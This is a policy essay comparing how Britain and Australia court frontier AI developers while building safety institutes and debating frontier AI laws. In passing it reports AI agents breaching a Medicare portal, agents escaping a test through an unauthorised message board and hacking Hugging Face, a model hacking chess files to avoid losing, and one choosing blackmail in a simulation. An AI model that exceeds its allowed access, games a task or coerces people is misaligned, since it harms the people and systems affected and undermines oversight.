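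Office tenants now face more competition for the best space. City AM's *Tech firms sign for 400,000 sq ft of London office space* reports that less than 1 per cent of prime offices are vacant, compared with a long-term average of 7 to 8 per cent. Prime rents in the City of London have risen by 46 per cent since 2020, though much of that rise must predate the AI boom. Demand is weaker across the whole market, and CBRE's total for the second quarter was 7 per cent below the ten-year average.

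The cost of hiring probably matters more to start-ups than rent. Dan Hyde, who runs the recruitment firm Erevena, warns that the American companies make it harder for local ones to hire top people. Nobody seems to have measured how much this has raised salaries. Large laboratories also train people who later found companies, as some former DeepMind staff have done, but that benefit takes years to appear, and start-ups have to replace the engineers they lose immediately.

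Britain's safety institute hires from the same pool of researchers as Anthropic and OpenAI, and each new research office in London gives the institute's staff another better-paid alternative nearby. A government that attracts frontier developers partly through its safety expertise may therefore find it harder to keep its experts.

### Host or customer

In July 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, the government's senior scientific advisers, warned that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*). In a letter, the council asked ministers to decide where Britain needs its own capability and where it can safely depend on foreign suppliers. It also suggested trying British models in public services, with time on national supercomputers, while keeping access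 to the best foreign models.

When the United States banned exports of Anthropic's models in June, Britain asked for an exemption. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials had signalled there was "zero chance" of one. Anthropic had signed its London lease two months before the ban, but the lease gave British users no protection.

Hosting the company did not guarantee the safety institute access to Anthropic's models either. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The refusal was part of the interruption the White House had requested. Anthropic's White had praised British institutions in April for understanding AI safety, but the company may have had little choice, since Washington had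 shown in June that it could take a model off the market.

By October, relations had recovered enough that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a £100 million biosecurity laboratory in Britain (Koopman, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*). Unlike the offices, the laboratory is for safety work, so it is a better example of such work attracting support from developers.

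MPs have found that a company's London office gives them little leverage over it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It attributed most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and technology committee, asked for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

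In a letter with the same title, sent that day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition before public safety. This criticism is a little unfair, because information that speeds up rival developers could also increase the danger. But that is an objection to publishing the document, and a committee can read it in private. Anthropic had also given METR access voluntarily, which few developers have done to this extent, and it may be less willing to do so again if the result is a public argument with MPs.

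### The officials who joined Anthropic

Several people who shaped Britain's AI policy have since taken roles with Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the safety institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser to the company in 2025. Liam Booth-Smith, his former Downing Street chief of staff, also works there. Matt Clifford's appointment caused the most trouble.

Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, advised the prime minister on AI and was the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He intended to remain ARIA's chair. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government department had already reviewed the overlap between the two roles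 and approved safeguards.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, calling the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" because much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah still thought that "questions remain" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

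The science minister, Chris McDonald, answered her in a letter of 18 September. The table sets her questions beside the replies in McDonald (2026).

| What Onwurah asked | What McDonald replied |
|---|---|
| What assessment took place before Clifford could keep the post? | Officials learned of the job on 31 July, applied the code of conduct for board members and agreed safeguards in August |
| How would the government protect ARIA's independence? | Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic |
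| What would stop him sharing commercially valuable information? | He must not use what he learned at ARIA to Anthropic's advantage |
| Is any conflict too serious to manage in this way? | No direct answer |

Officials had about a month to consider the conflict of interest and decided they could manage it, but the arrangement ended less than a week after it became public. Britain's safety institute had set a stricter example when its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his shares in Anthropic.

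McDonald also let Clifford stay on as ARIA's chair until 6 November, which meant Clifford held both posts for about nine weeks. Under tougher rules for that period, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways to improve how the department handles conflicts of interest in general.

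openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) makes a wider complaint, that British start-ups now have to compete with the man who was meant to champion them. Clifford may sincerely believe that Anthropic is the best place to make AI safer, and a company that deals with governments will want people who understand them. But the safeguards dealt only with ARIA, and Clifford had also advised the prime minister on AI. What he learned in Downing Street is probably more useful than what he learned at ARIA to a company that Britain is trying to attract and whose models it tests.

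## Australia: a safety institute and an agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government in Canberra two weeks before the company announced its larger London office. He said Australia's investment in AI safety made it a natural partner. The government later released some of its briefing papers for the visit under freedom-of-information law. In them, officials attributed Anthropic's interest in building data centres in Australia to renewable energy.

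### The National AI Plan

Australia's Labor government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan aims to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. New Kerala's *Australian govt releases national AI plan* (2025) lists data-centre investment and retraining for workers whose jobs AI affects among the plan's priorities. The government also committed to making agreements with leading AI companies. On its page about the first agreement, the Australian Government says these agreements are meant to encourage responsible development and help "attract investment, and improve safety".

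For safety, the government relied on existing laws and a new institute. Ed Husic, a former industry minister, had proposed ten mandatory guardrails that would have required AI developers to manage risks, test their systems, handle complaints and accept outside assessments. The government shelved them when it released the plan, which Region (2025) described as giving business what it wanted. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended against mandatory guardrails that August. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), the commission favoured existing laws that apply to any technology, to avoid discouraging innovation.

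Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, gave another reason in a speech in Sydney in early July 2026. He argued in *AI Safety Forum* that AI will affect every part of the economy, and that regulators who already understand their sectors can apply "faster rules" than a new authority could. The argument makes sense for a diagnostic tool, which has to satisfy the medical regulator whether or not it contains AI. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, because no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself.

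The Australian institute was supposed to fill part of that gap. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) assigned it to assess new AI capabilities, help regulators and advise where the law needs to change. The institute has no regulatory powers.

By the time of Charlton's speech, the institute was testing frontier models with partners he did not name. Kate Conroy heads it, and its staff include people who have worked at Britain's institute and Google DeepMind. That is some evidence that a new institute can recruit specialists, though Charlton did not say how many there were or whether any had moved to Australia for the job. In May Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, which can save a country that starts late years of work.

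One of the institute's first projects, with the non-profit Gradient Institute, concerns AI agents that interact with one another. Charlton compared them to city traffic, which can jam even when every driver obeys the rules. A false instruction could also spread from one company's agent to many others, and no company would see the whole problem. In a second project, the national science agency, CSIRO, is studying how people can check that very capable systems do what their users intend.

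### Charlton's argument about trust

Charlton wanted to "bury the idea that safety and innovation are rivals". His argument has four steps:

1. Public trust in AI is low.
2. People use AI less when they distrust it.
3. People trust AI more when it is safer.
4. Safety therefore helps the economy to grow.

He gave no figures for the first step, but a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG provides good evidence for it. Only 36 per cent of Australians were willing to trust AI. Just 30 per cent thought its benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

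The second step is weaker. Half of the Australians in the same survey used AI regularly, so at least 14 per cent used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Capital Brief reported that Australia ranks seventh of 116 countries for AI use in Anthropic's own index. Distrust has evidently not stopped Australians from trying chatbots, and Pew found the same in the United States. It could still matter in the hospitals, schools and public services where the government hopes to see AI used, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may not want one to read their medical scan.

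People may also come to trust a technology after they start using it. In a speech in mid-July, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, recalled an early job at a bank, where his target was to persuade 20 per cent of customers to give up their passbooks and trust a cash machine. Most people now bank on their phones, and they probably came to trust the technology mainly because it worked.

The third step requires people to notice that AI has become safer. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 77 per cent of Australians said AI needed regulation, and only 30 per cent thought current laws and safeguards were adequate. The second figure is a problem for the government, which had just decided to rely on current laws. But these are opinions about rules, and no study seems to have examined whether a country's AI use rose after it passed a safety law or opened a testing institute. The closest evidence,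 from the experiments with labels and certificates described earlier, is mixed.

Safety testing can also reduce trust, as the warning labels did. Charlton described an AI that hacked a chess program's files to avoid losing, and another that chose blackmail in 96 per cent of trials in a simulated office. These examples made a strong case for testing, but they would do little to encourage a nervous listener to use AI more. A government that judges its institute by how much adoption rises may therefore be disappointed even when the institute does good work.

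The argument also doesn't match the institute well. Charlton distinguished everyday harms, such as unfair automated decisions, from frontier risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. Everyday harms are the most likely to put a patient or a small business off using AI, and existing regulators deal with those. The institute has a role in both, but Charlton presented it mainly as a way to understand frontier risks. The best reason for that work is that it might prevent a disaster, which would be reason enough even if the work had no effect on adoption.

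Even if all four steps are right, they explain only why Australians would use more AI, not why a foreign firm would invest there.

### The memorandum, clause by clause

The memorandum of 1 April 2026 was the first agreement with a company under the plan. The Australian Government (2026) published the text the same day. Its first clause is a statement of shared views, and the table summarises the rest.

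| Clause | What it covers | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Technical exchanges with the Australian institute and similar bodies about AI's abilities and risks | No promise of access to any model |
| 2.2 | A larger presence in Australia, and research with universities, including on safety | Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" |
| 3.1 | Anthropic's data on how people use AI, to study its effects on natural resources, farming, health care and finance | No timetable |
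| 3.2 | Energy supply and transmission | Anthropic "welcomes opportunities to engage" |
| 3.3 | The government's expectations of data centres | Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with them |
| 4.1 | Forecasts of the infrastructure that frontier AI needs, to help make Australia a "trusted regional hub" | No sums or sites |
| 5.1 to 5.3 | Start-ups, skills, researchers' access to Anthropic's infrastructure, and AI in the public service | Mostly intentions |

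The two sides describe the memorandum as a statement of intent without legal effect, and either could withdraw from it.

On safety, Anthropic promised more in its own announcement than in the memorandum. Anthropic (2026) said it would share findings about its models' risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations, as it does with the American, British and Japanese institutes. It also promised the government its Economic Index data. The data could help officials see which jobs AI is changing, but they cover only Anthropic's own products.

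Anthropic announced its Sydney office, which it described as its fourth in the Asia-Pacific region, on 11 March, three weeks before the memorandum was signed. The memorandum therefore did not bring about the office, although negotiations were already under way and the prospect of an agreement may have helped. The memorandum's only term on further expansion is a request that Anthropic consider it.

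The data-centre clause has the firmest wording. The expectations, published on 23 March, favour projects that use clean energy, hire Australians and do not harm nearby communities, but they were not law at the time. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that officials consulted Anthropic while drafting the expectations and had agreed by 12 March to send it a draft. Consulting companies that might build data centres is normal, but Anthropic's promise to follow the expectations means a little less because the company had a chance to influence them.

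The phrase "trusted regional hub" comes under the heading of supply-chain security. There it refers to a place where companies can safely put computers, and has little to do with testing AI models.

Anthropic's main gift was A$3 million in credits for using Claude, shared among the Australian National University, the Murdoch Children's Research Institute, the Garvan Institute and Curtin University. They will use the credits mainly for medical research and computing education, and none of the announced projects is about AI safety. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value.

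Rintoul's *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government* gave the impression that much more money was involved. The memorandum mentions no sum, and IT Brief Australia noted that Anthropic had put no value on the data centres it was considering.

### Why Anthropic chose Australia

The minister for industry, Tim Ayres, said the agreement showed that Australia was "open for business", as long as investment suited its priorities and values. He expected it to strengthen Australia's position "as an attractive place to invest" (Ayres and Charlton, 2026, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*). Amodei gave the explanation that advocates of safety policy would have hoped for: "Australia's investment in AI safety makes it a natural partner for responsible AI development."

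That investment was still small when Amodei spoke. The institute existed as a unit of the industry department, but officials were holding information sessions that month about setting it up. It was in its first weeks of operation when Charlton gave his speech in July. Amodei may have been praising the government's intentions. He was also explaining the choice of a partner for safety work, which is a different decision from choosing where to build a data centre.

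The briefing for ministers was more direct about investment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026) listed encouraging Anthropic's investment as the first aim of the meeting. It suggested Australia's "stable and secure operating context", renewable energy, land and talent as selling points. Officials wrote that the potential for cheap renewable energy drew Anthropic to Australia for data centres. They mentioned the safety institute as a subject for cooperation but did not suggest using it to win investment.

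Albanese (2026) gave a similar list in *AI in Australia's interests*, his speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. He said investors look for good universities, minerals, space, sunlight, ties to Asia, reliable courts and a stable democracy. Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon when it signed the memorandum, so political stability may have appealed to it more than usual.

Three weeks after the Anthropic agreement, the Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Microsoft that opens in nearly the same words, so the government was not looking only for companies with a reputation for safety.

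Anthropic's plans have since grown. In July the *Australian Financial Review* reported a data-centre plan worth A$21.6 billion, 7,200 times the face value of the research credits. In *Anthropic’s $21.6b Aussie grab*, Switzer (2026) called the plan far more than an average infrastructure deal. The Chinese finance site 凤凰网财经 (2026), summarising the same report, said Anthropic was seeking at least 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity and wanted 1 gigawatt running by the end of 2027.

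In September Anthropic signed its first Australian lease, at a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus near Brisbane. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, expected the campus to begin operating in 2027. The lease is a firmer commitment than anything in the memorandum, but the reported A$21.6 billion has not yet been spent. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site citing Reuters, said the attractions were a favourable political environment and plentiful renewable energy. The favourable political environment might include the memorandum and Australia's safety policy, but it could equally mean that politicians welcome data centres.

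Public trust could affect this kind of investment in a way Charlton did not discuss. Data centres need planning permission and a lot of power, and local opposition can stop them. 凤凰网财经 linked Anthropic's search abroad to opposition in the United States, where the developer QTS had just abandoned a very large project in Virginia after protests and lawsuits. In August Albanese told business leaders that he wanted frontier AI investment but had to protect its "social licence", or public acceptance (MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026)). If Australians accept data centres more readily than Americans do, developers have a good reason to build in Australia.

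That kind of trust depends on electricity bills and water, which a model-testing institute can do little about, but Albanese's July proposals addressed both. He promised to make the data-centre expectations law, requiring large new centres to pay their full share of grid connections and supply as much energy to the grid as they used. He argued that clear national standards would appeal to investors by speeding up approvals. He also warned that trying to legislate for every risk could mean "missing out on investment altogether". Anthropic signed the Brisbane lease two months after the speech, so the prospect of binding rules on energy and water did not deter it.

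### Testing a company the department wants to attract

Ayres's department is responsible for both attracting Anthropic and testing AI models. According to the briefing for the Amodei meeting, officials consulted internal units of the department including the institute and the office that handles business grants. The manager of the department's AI Investment Section was the contact for a related briefing.

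Suppose the institute found a serious flaw in a new Claude model while Anthropic was choosing between sites in Queensland and Japan. Without ordering the testers to hide it, a senior official could ask for more checks or leave the finding out of a public summary, and have a respectable reason for either. There is no sign that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to detect. The institute also depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models.

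The main written safeguard is in the memorandum, which gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions and leaves the government free to work with Anthropic's competitors. These terms are sensible, but they do not cover the institute's tests, because a test result is not a regulatory decision. The institute's lack of powers offers partial protection, since Anthropic does not need its approval to sell anything. The institute's links with Britain and Canada may also help, because a lenient Australian result would look odd beside a stricter British one.

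Ministers also promised that the institute would work transparently. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a company shares an unreleased model, and in March officials were negotiating a confidentiality deed with Anthropic alongside the memorandum. A rule about what the institute must publish, and who can delay publication, would strengthen the promise. Another solution would be to move the testers out of the department that seeks the investment.

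Critics have mostly objected to the government's priorities. In July ministers announced AI safety priorities. Fraser (2026), writing for a university research centre, welcomed the renewed interest in AI safety but questioned the priorities. The priorities Fraser lists are a duty of care for digital services, privacy, safety at work, consumer protection and automated decisions by government. All of these matter and fit the argument about public trust, but none is a rule for developers of frontier models.

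The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes a more ambitious role for Australia: helping verify that countries keep their promises about AI, much as inspectors do for nuclear weapons. This might attract specialists, because few countries offer such work. But other governments would accept Australia's findings only if they believed its inspectors were independent, and they would have reason to ask whether the data centres near Brisbane affect that independence.

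### The breach of a Medicare website

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first hack of a government website by an AI agent. In early July, Charlton told his audience that the time to deal with such behaviour was "while it's still confined to the testing lab", but the breach had already happened, though he could not have known about it.

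The government slowly learned of the breach from OpenAI. The dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports and OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gained access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI found the activity while reviewing earlier training and evaluation |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the website |
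| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency told Australia's cyber-intelligence service |
| 22 September | The agency first asked OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took 84 days to report the breach, though it knew about the breach for only the last few weeks of that time. It apologised for the breach and the delay. The Australian agency then waited another 12 days to ask OpenAI for details.

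The breach exposed a weakness in the plan's approach to safety. OpenAI found the breach in records of training and evaluation, so a test just before a model's release might well have come too late. The government had also relied on existing laws, partly because they were ready to use, but *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the agent's actions had broken any Australian law.

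A rapid review made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider compulsory incident reports and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Albanese accepted all of them on 10 November and announced a new AI safety regulator. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to let independent evaluators test their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and report incidents quickly, or face large penalties (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). They would also have to assess risks and publish information about their safety frameworks, according to Lexie White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

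These duties resemble the guardrails the government shelved 11 months earlier, but apply only to frontier developers. The politics had changed in that time, though the case for such duties had changed little. Albanese exaggerated when he called Australia the "first mover", because the EU's duties for frontier models began in August 2025 and California's law took effect in January 2026.

It is too early to know whether the rules will affect investment. Anthropic signed its Brisbane lease about a week before the government disclosed the breach, without knowing that the new duties were coming. Moving the data centre abroad would not exempt the company if it still operated in Australia. Parliament has yet to pass the legislation, and the government has not set the penalties. If the law passes, evaluators will have a legal right to test Anthropic's models instead of depending on a memorandum that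 the company can ignore.

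## Britain's dispute over a frontier AI law

Britain's Labour Party promised a law on frontier developers more than two years before Australia did. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes Labour's 2024 election manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won that July, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

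Ministers first prepared a short bill that would have made companies submit large models to the AI Security Institute for testing, and they hoped to publish it by Christmas 2024. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill after Donald Trump's election because they wanted to align with his administration and were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June the newspaper reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a "comprehensive" bill that also covered copyright, which would take at least another year.

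The accounts of the Christmas delay came from unnamed Labour sources, and the two motives are hard to separate because most of the companies Britain hoped to attract were American. Even so, this is the clearest British example of a government holding back a safety measure to promote an industry. The measure was mild, since the leading developers had already agreed to let the institute test their models and the bill would mostly have made that promise legally binding.

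Kyle's wider bill was probably the bigger obstacle. Safety rules for frontier models affect a handful of companies, while copyright sets AI developers against authors, musicians, newspapers and film studios. By combining the two, Kyle delayed the safety rules until the much harder dispute over copyright could be settled.

The fear that caution would cost Britain money predates the Labour government. IT Pro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports that a House of Lords committee warned in early 2024 that the country could miss an AI "goldrush". The committee thought ministers exaggerated the threat to human existence and should worry more about nearer dangers such as cyberattacks. By autumn 2026, AI agents were carrying out cyberattacks, and campaigners for a frontier law cited these attacks as a reason to pass one.

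### Pressure on a new prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected Burnham to struggle to balance domestic priorities with "a sharpening geopolitical environment". Ritchie urged him to keep the 2024 promise, arguing that the case for it no longer relied on guesses about the future. The best systems of 2024 could barely search the web on their own, but Anthropic's Mythos model had since found thousands of new security flaws.

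In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the incident in the same House of Commons letter that questioned Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic. She asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after such an incident.

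The companies then gave MPs another reason to doubt those commitments. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about Anthropic's decision to withhold its latest model from the institute. Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, and that OpenAI was reportedly withholding one too. The White House had requested this 17-day interruption.

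### Narayan's reasons for waiting

Narayan did not rule out a law. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, he kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). A few days later, he said more bluntly at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports Narayan's claim that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

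John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train models on material they own or license. If they copy other work without permission, its owners can sue them, but they are unlikely to have committed a crime. The courts have not settled the question. Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator, then dropped that part of its claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

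Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would apply only to models built in Britain, while British hospitals, banks and government departments are exposed to models built anywhere. For example, OpenAI did not need an Australian data centre for its agent to break into Australia's Medicare website. And if copyright law prevents frontier training in Britain, it must already deter more investment than a testing law would, because companies could keep building under a testing law.

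Narayan's view of the risks helps explain his reluctance. He told Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, that he worried most about cyberattacks, and also about biological and chemical weapons and models that exceed their instructions. He thought it took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to get from there to human extinction. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". A minister who worries mainly about cyberattacks will tend to fund defences before regulating developers. But he also told Ahmed that testing was "good but clearly insufficient", which supporters of a law had been arguing.

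Narayan (2026) gave a fuller account at Imperial College London on 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that "we won't look to law alone". He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He said the four inspectors were a modest start, but they established that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws.

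The comparison is a good one, but it supports passing a law at least as well as it supports waiting. The Act of Parliament that created the inspectors also gave them the right to enter factories. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical experts, compared with four inspectors then, but it has no right to enter any premises.

### What the companies told MPs

Byrne's committee held a hearing the next day. According to UK Parliament, the witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist. Koopman (2026) covered the hearing in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta then sent policy executives. Anthropic's was Liam Booth-Smith, once Rishi Sunak's chief of staff.

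In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had given the companies notice of possible questions. MPs wanted to know whether the law should require safety tests before release, or whether companies should decide for themselves which models were powerful enough to need them. They also planned to ask whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its users or copying itself without permission.

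The companies disagreed. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". Byrne wants new rules, so his description is hardly neutral, but OpenAI and the chief executive of Meta had already taken opposite sides over Trump's draft testing order in May.

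The disagreement makes it harder to claim that "the industry" would leave if Britain legislated. Burnham later said that people in the laboratories had told him "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). That is some evidence that developers would tolerate rules, but a private remark to a prime minister doesn't commit anyone to supporting them, and a company can want intervention without wanting a British statute. A large developer might also welcome duties that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

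Senior officials spoke last. Byrne said they admitted that the government had still not decided how or when it would act.

### The Commons report and its ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The MPs argued that Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if its use spreads throughout the economy, which will not happen unless people trust it. Agents that broke out of tests and into government systems had damaged that trust. The MPs therefore concluded that better control of the risks would help the economy grow.

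This is the adoption claim again, and it has the same weakness as in Australia. People can trust AI less after an agent escapes and still use it just as much. Most of the British firms interviewed in 2025 said distrust had not held back their use of AI, but the interviews took place before any of these incidents, and a bank might now be more cautious about giving an agent access to its accounts.

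MPs also hoped that Britain could lead the world in exporting AI assurance. A frontier law is poorly suited to that goal, because most of the assurance market is for checking business software.

The committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The state has no legal power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify companies' safety claims.
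4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on the use of models inside the company before release.
5. Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Companies do not have to report incidents.
7. The state has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases, as when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.
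9. People harmed by AI have inadequate ways to obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Filling one gap in Britain's AI rules may achieve little if others remain. A right of access would let the institute test an unreleased model even if the developer objected. But if the institute found that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the developer disagreed, the government would need a legal power to block the release. It would struggle to justify using that power without an agreed limit on risk. At present the institute can only give the developer its findings and advise ministers.

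The EU and several American states have already filled some of the same gaps. The US government's export ban in June also suggests that a government may be able to stop a model without a frontier AI law.

MPs recommended targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, because they did not think any single measure would be enough. The duty to prevent harm would be the most important for a company deciding whether to invest. A general duty stays relevant as the technology changes, but a developer can't be sure what it requires until a regulator issues guidance or a court decides a case. British employers, who have a similar duty to protect their workers, rely on guidance from a specialist regulator, but the committee noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator.

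### Where the £400 billion comes from

The committee opened its report with an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity (output per hour of work) over the next decade. It said this could mean "up to £38 billion" of extra output a year and an economy "up to £400 billion larger after ten years".

Both sums use only the top of the range. If 1.3 per cent of the economy is £38 billion, the economy is about £2.92 trillion. An extra 1.3 per cent a year for ten years gives 2.92 × (1.013¹⁰ − 1), or about £0.40 trillion. The same calculation with 0.4 per cent gives about £0.12 trillion.

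| | At 0.4 points a year | At 1.3 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output added by one year of faster growth | £12 billion | £38 billion |
| Extra size of the economy after ten years | £120 billion | £400 billion |

The words "up to" make the committee's figures accurate, but the figures don't show that the OECD's range also includes a gain less than a third as large. The calculation also assumes that people keep working the same number of hours. If AI puts many people out of work, output per hour could rise by 1.3 points while total output rises by less.

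The more serious problem is that the £400 billion measures the benefit of using AI, not of making it safe. A law deserves credit only for the difference it makes to adoption. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would add 0.8 points a year without a law and 0.9 points with one. The law would then be worth about £30 billion after ten years, hundreds of times the institute's annual budget. But if compliance slowed adoption and reduced the gain to 0.7 points, the law would cost about the same amount. The OECD's range can't show which is more likely, so an opponent of the law could cite the £400 billion just as easily.

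### The human rights committee's different bill

Two months earlier, another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), after ten evidence sessions with academics, campaigners, companies and regulators. The committee concluded that the government's approach had been "to focus on the growth benefits", although the government had taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. The delayed bill supports that judgement. The committee had finished taking evidence before most of the autumn's events, so its criticism applies better to Kyle's period than to Burnham's.

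The committee wanted an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses, such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline without good cause, and facial recognition in public places. Such a bill would affect thousands of British employers and public bodies, while Labour's manifesto promise concerned a handful of developers, most of them American.

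Politicians use "AI bill" to mean both the human rights committee's proposals and a rule that would apply only to the makers of the most powerful models, which confuses the argument about cost. A small recruitment firm has reason to worry about the committee's proposals, but it has little to fear from the narrower rule and might even gain from it.

The committee's point about liability suggests how a law could increase AI adoption. Developers often use contracts to pass legal responsibility to the companies that deploy their systems, which are usually smaller and know less about how the models work. A company that could have to pay for a developer's mistakes has a good reason not to buy the product. Returning some of the liability to developers could therefore increase adoption more directly than improving public trust in general, although developers would probably raise prices to recover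 part of the cost.

### Access by consent or by law

Companies show the institute their unreleased models voluntarily. In return they get expert testing, and the institute's approval of their cooperation is good publicity. They may also cooperate to avoid a law. If so, the threat of legislation already helps the institute, and ministers weaken its position if they seem unlikely ever to legislate.

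The business committee emphasised the limits of relying on companies' consent. A company can refuse access, keep quiet about an incident, or release a model that the institute considers dangerous. A law could deal with all of these, but it would be worse than a voluntary arrangement at making companies helpful.

A developer might voluntarily give the institute a new model for three weeks, switch off the safety filters so that testers can see the model's full abilities, and lend them two engineers. If Parliament then made three weeks of access compulsory, a resentful developer could obey the law while leaving the filters on and referring every question to its lawyers. The institute would then learn less than it did when access was voluntary. Parliament could require the filters to be off, but it would have to keep rewriting the law as models and testing methods changed.

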